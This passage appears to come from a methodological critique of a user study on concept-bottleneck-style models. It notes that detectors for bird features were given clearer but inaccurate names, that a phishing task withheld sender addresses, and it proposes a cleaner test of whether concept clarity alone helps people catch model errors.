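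Some of the clear names were also inaccurate. The "crested head" detector was trained on labels for a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector on labels for the colour of the nape. The researchers changed the names to make them easier to interpret. A participant who saw no crest and switched that box off was judging the name correctly, but the detector had never been trained to detect crests.

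Bogani and colleagues left the sender's address out of the emails because they didn't want people to reach an answer without using the concepts. That makes sense in an experiment, but the results then apply to people who have little other evidence. In a real inbox, a suspicious address might be more useful than all six boxes.

Researchers could test the effect of clarity alone by showing everyone the same emails and answers, but giving half the participants vague concepts, such as "time pressure", and the other half specific ones, such as "gives a deadline". Both groups would need equally accurate detectors and equally detailed instructions. The test would also need far more than six emails that the model gets wrong, since only those show whether people can catch its mistakes.
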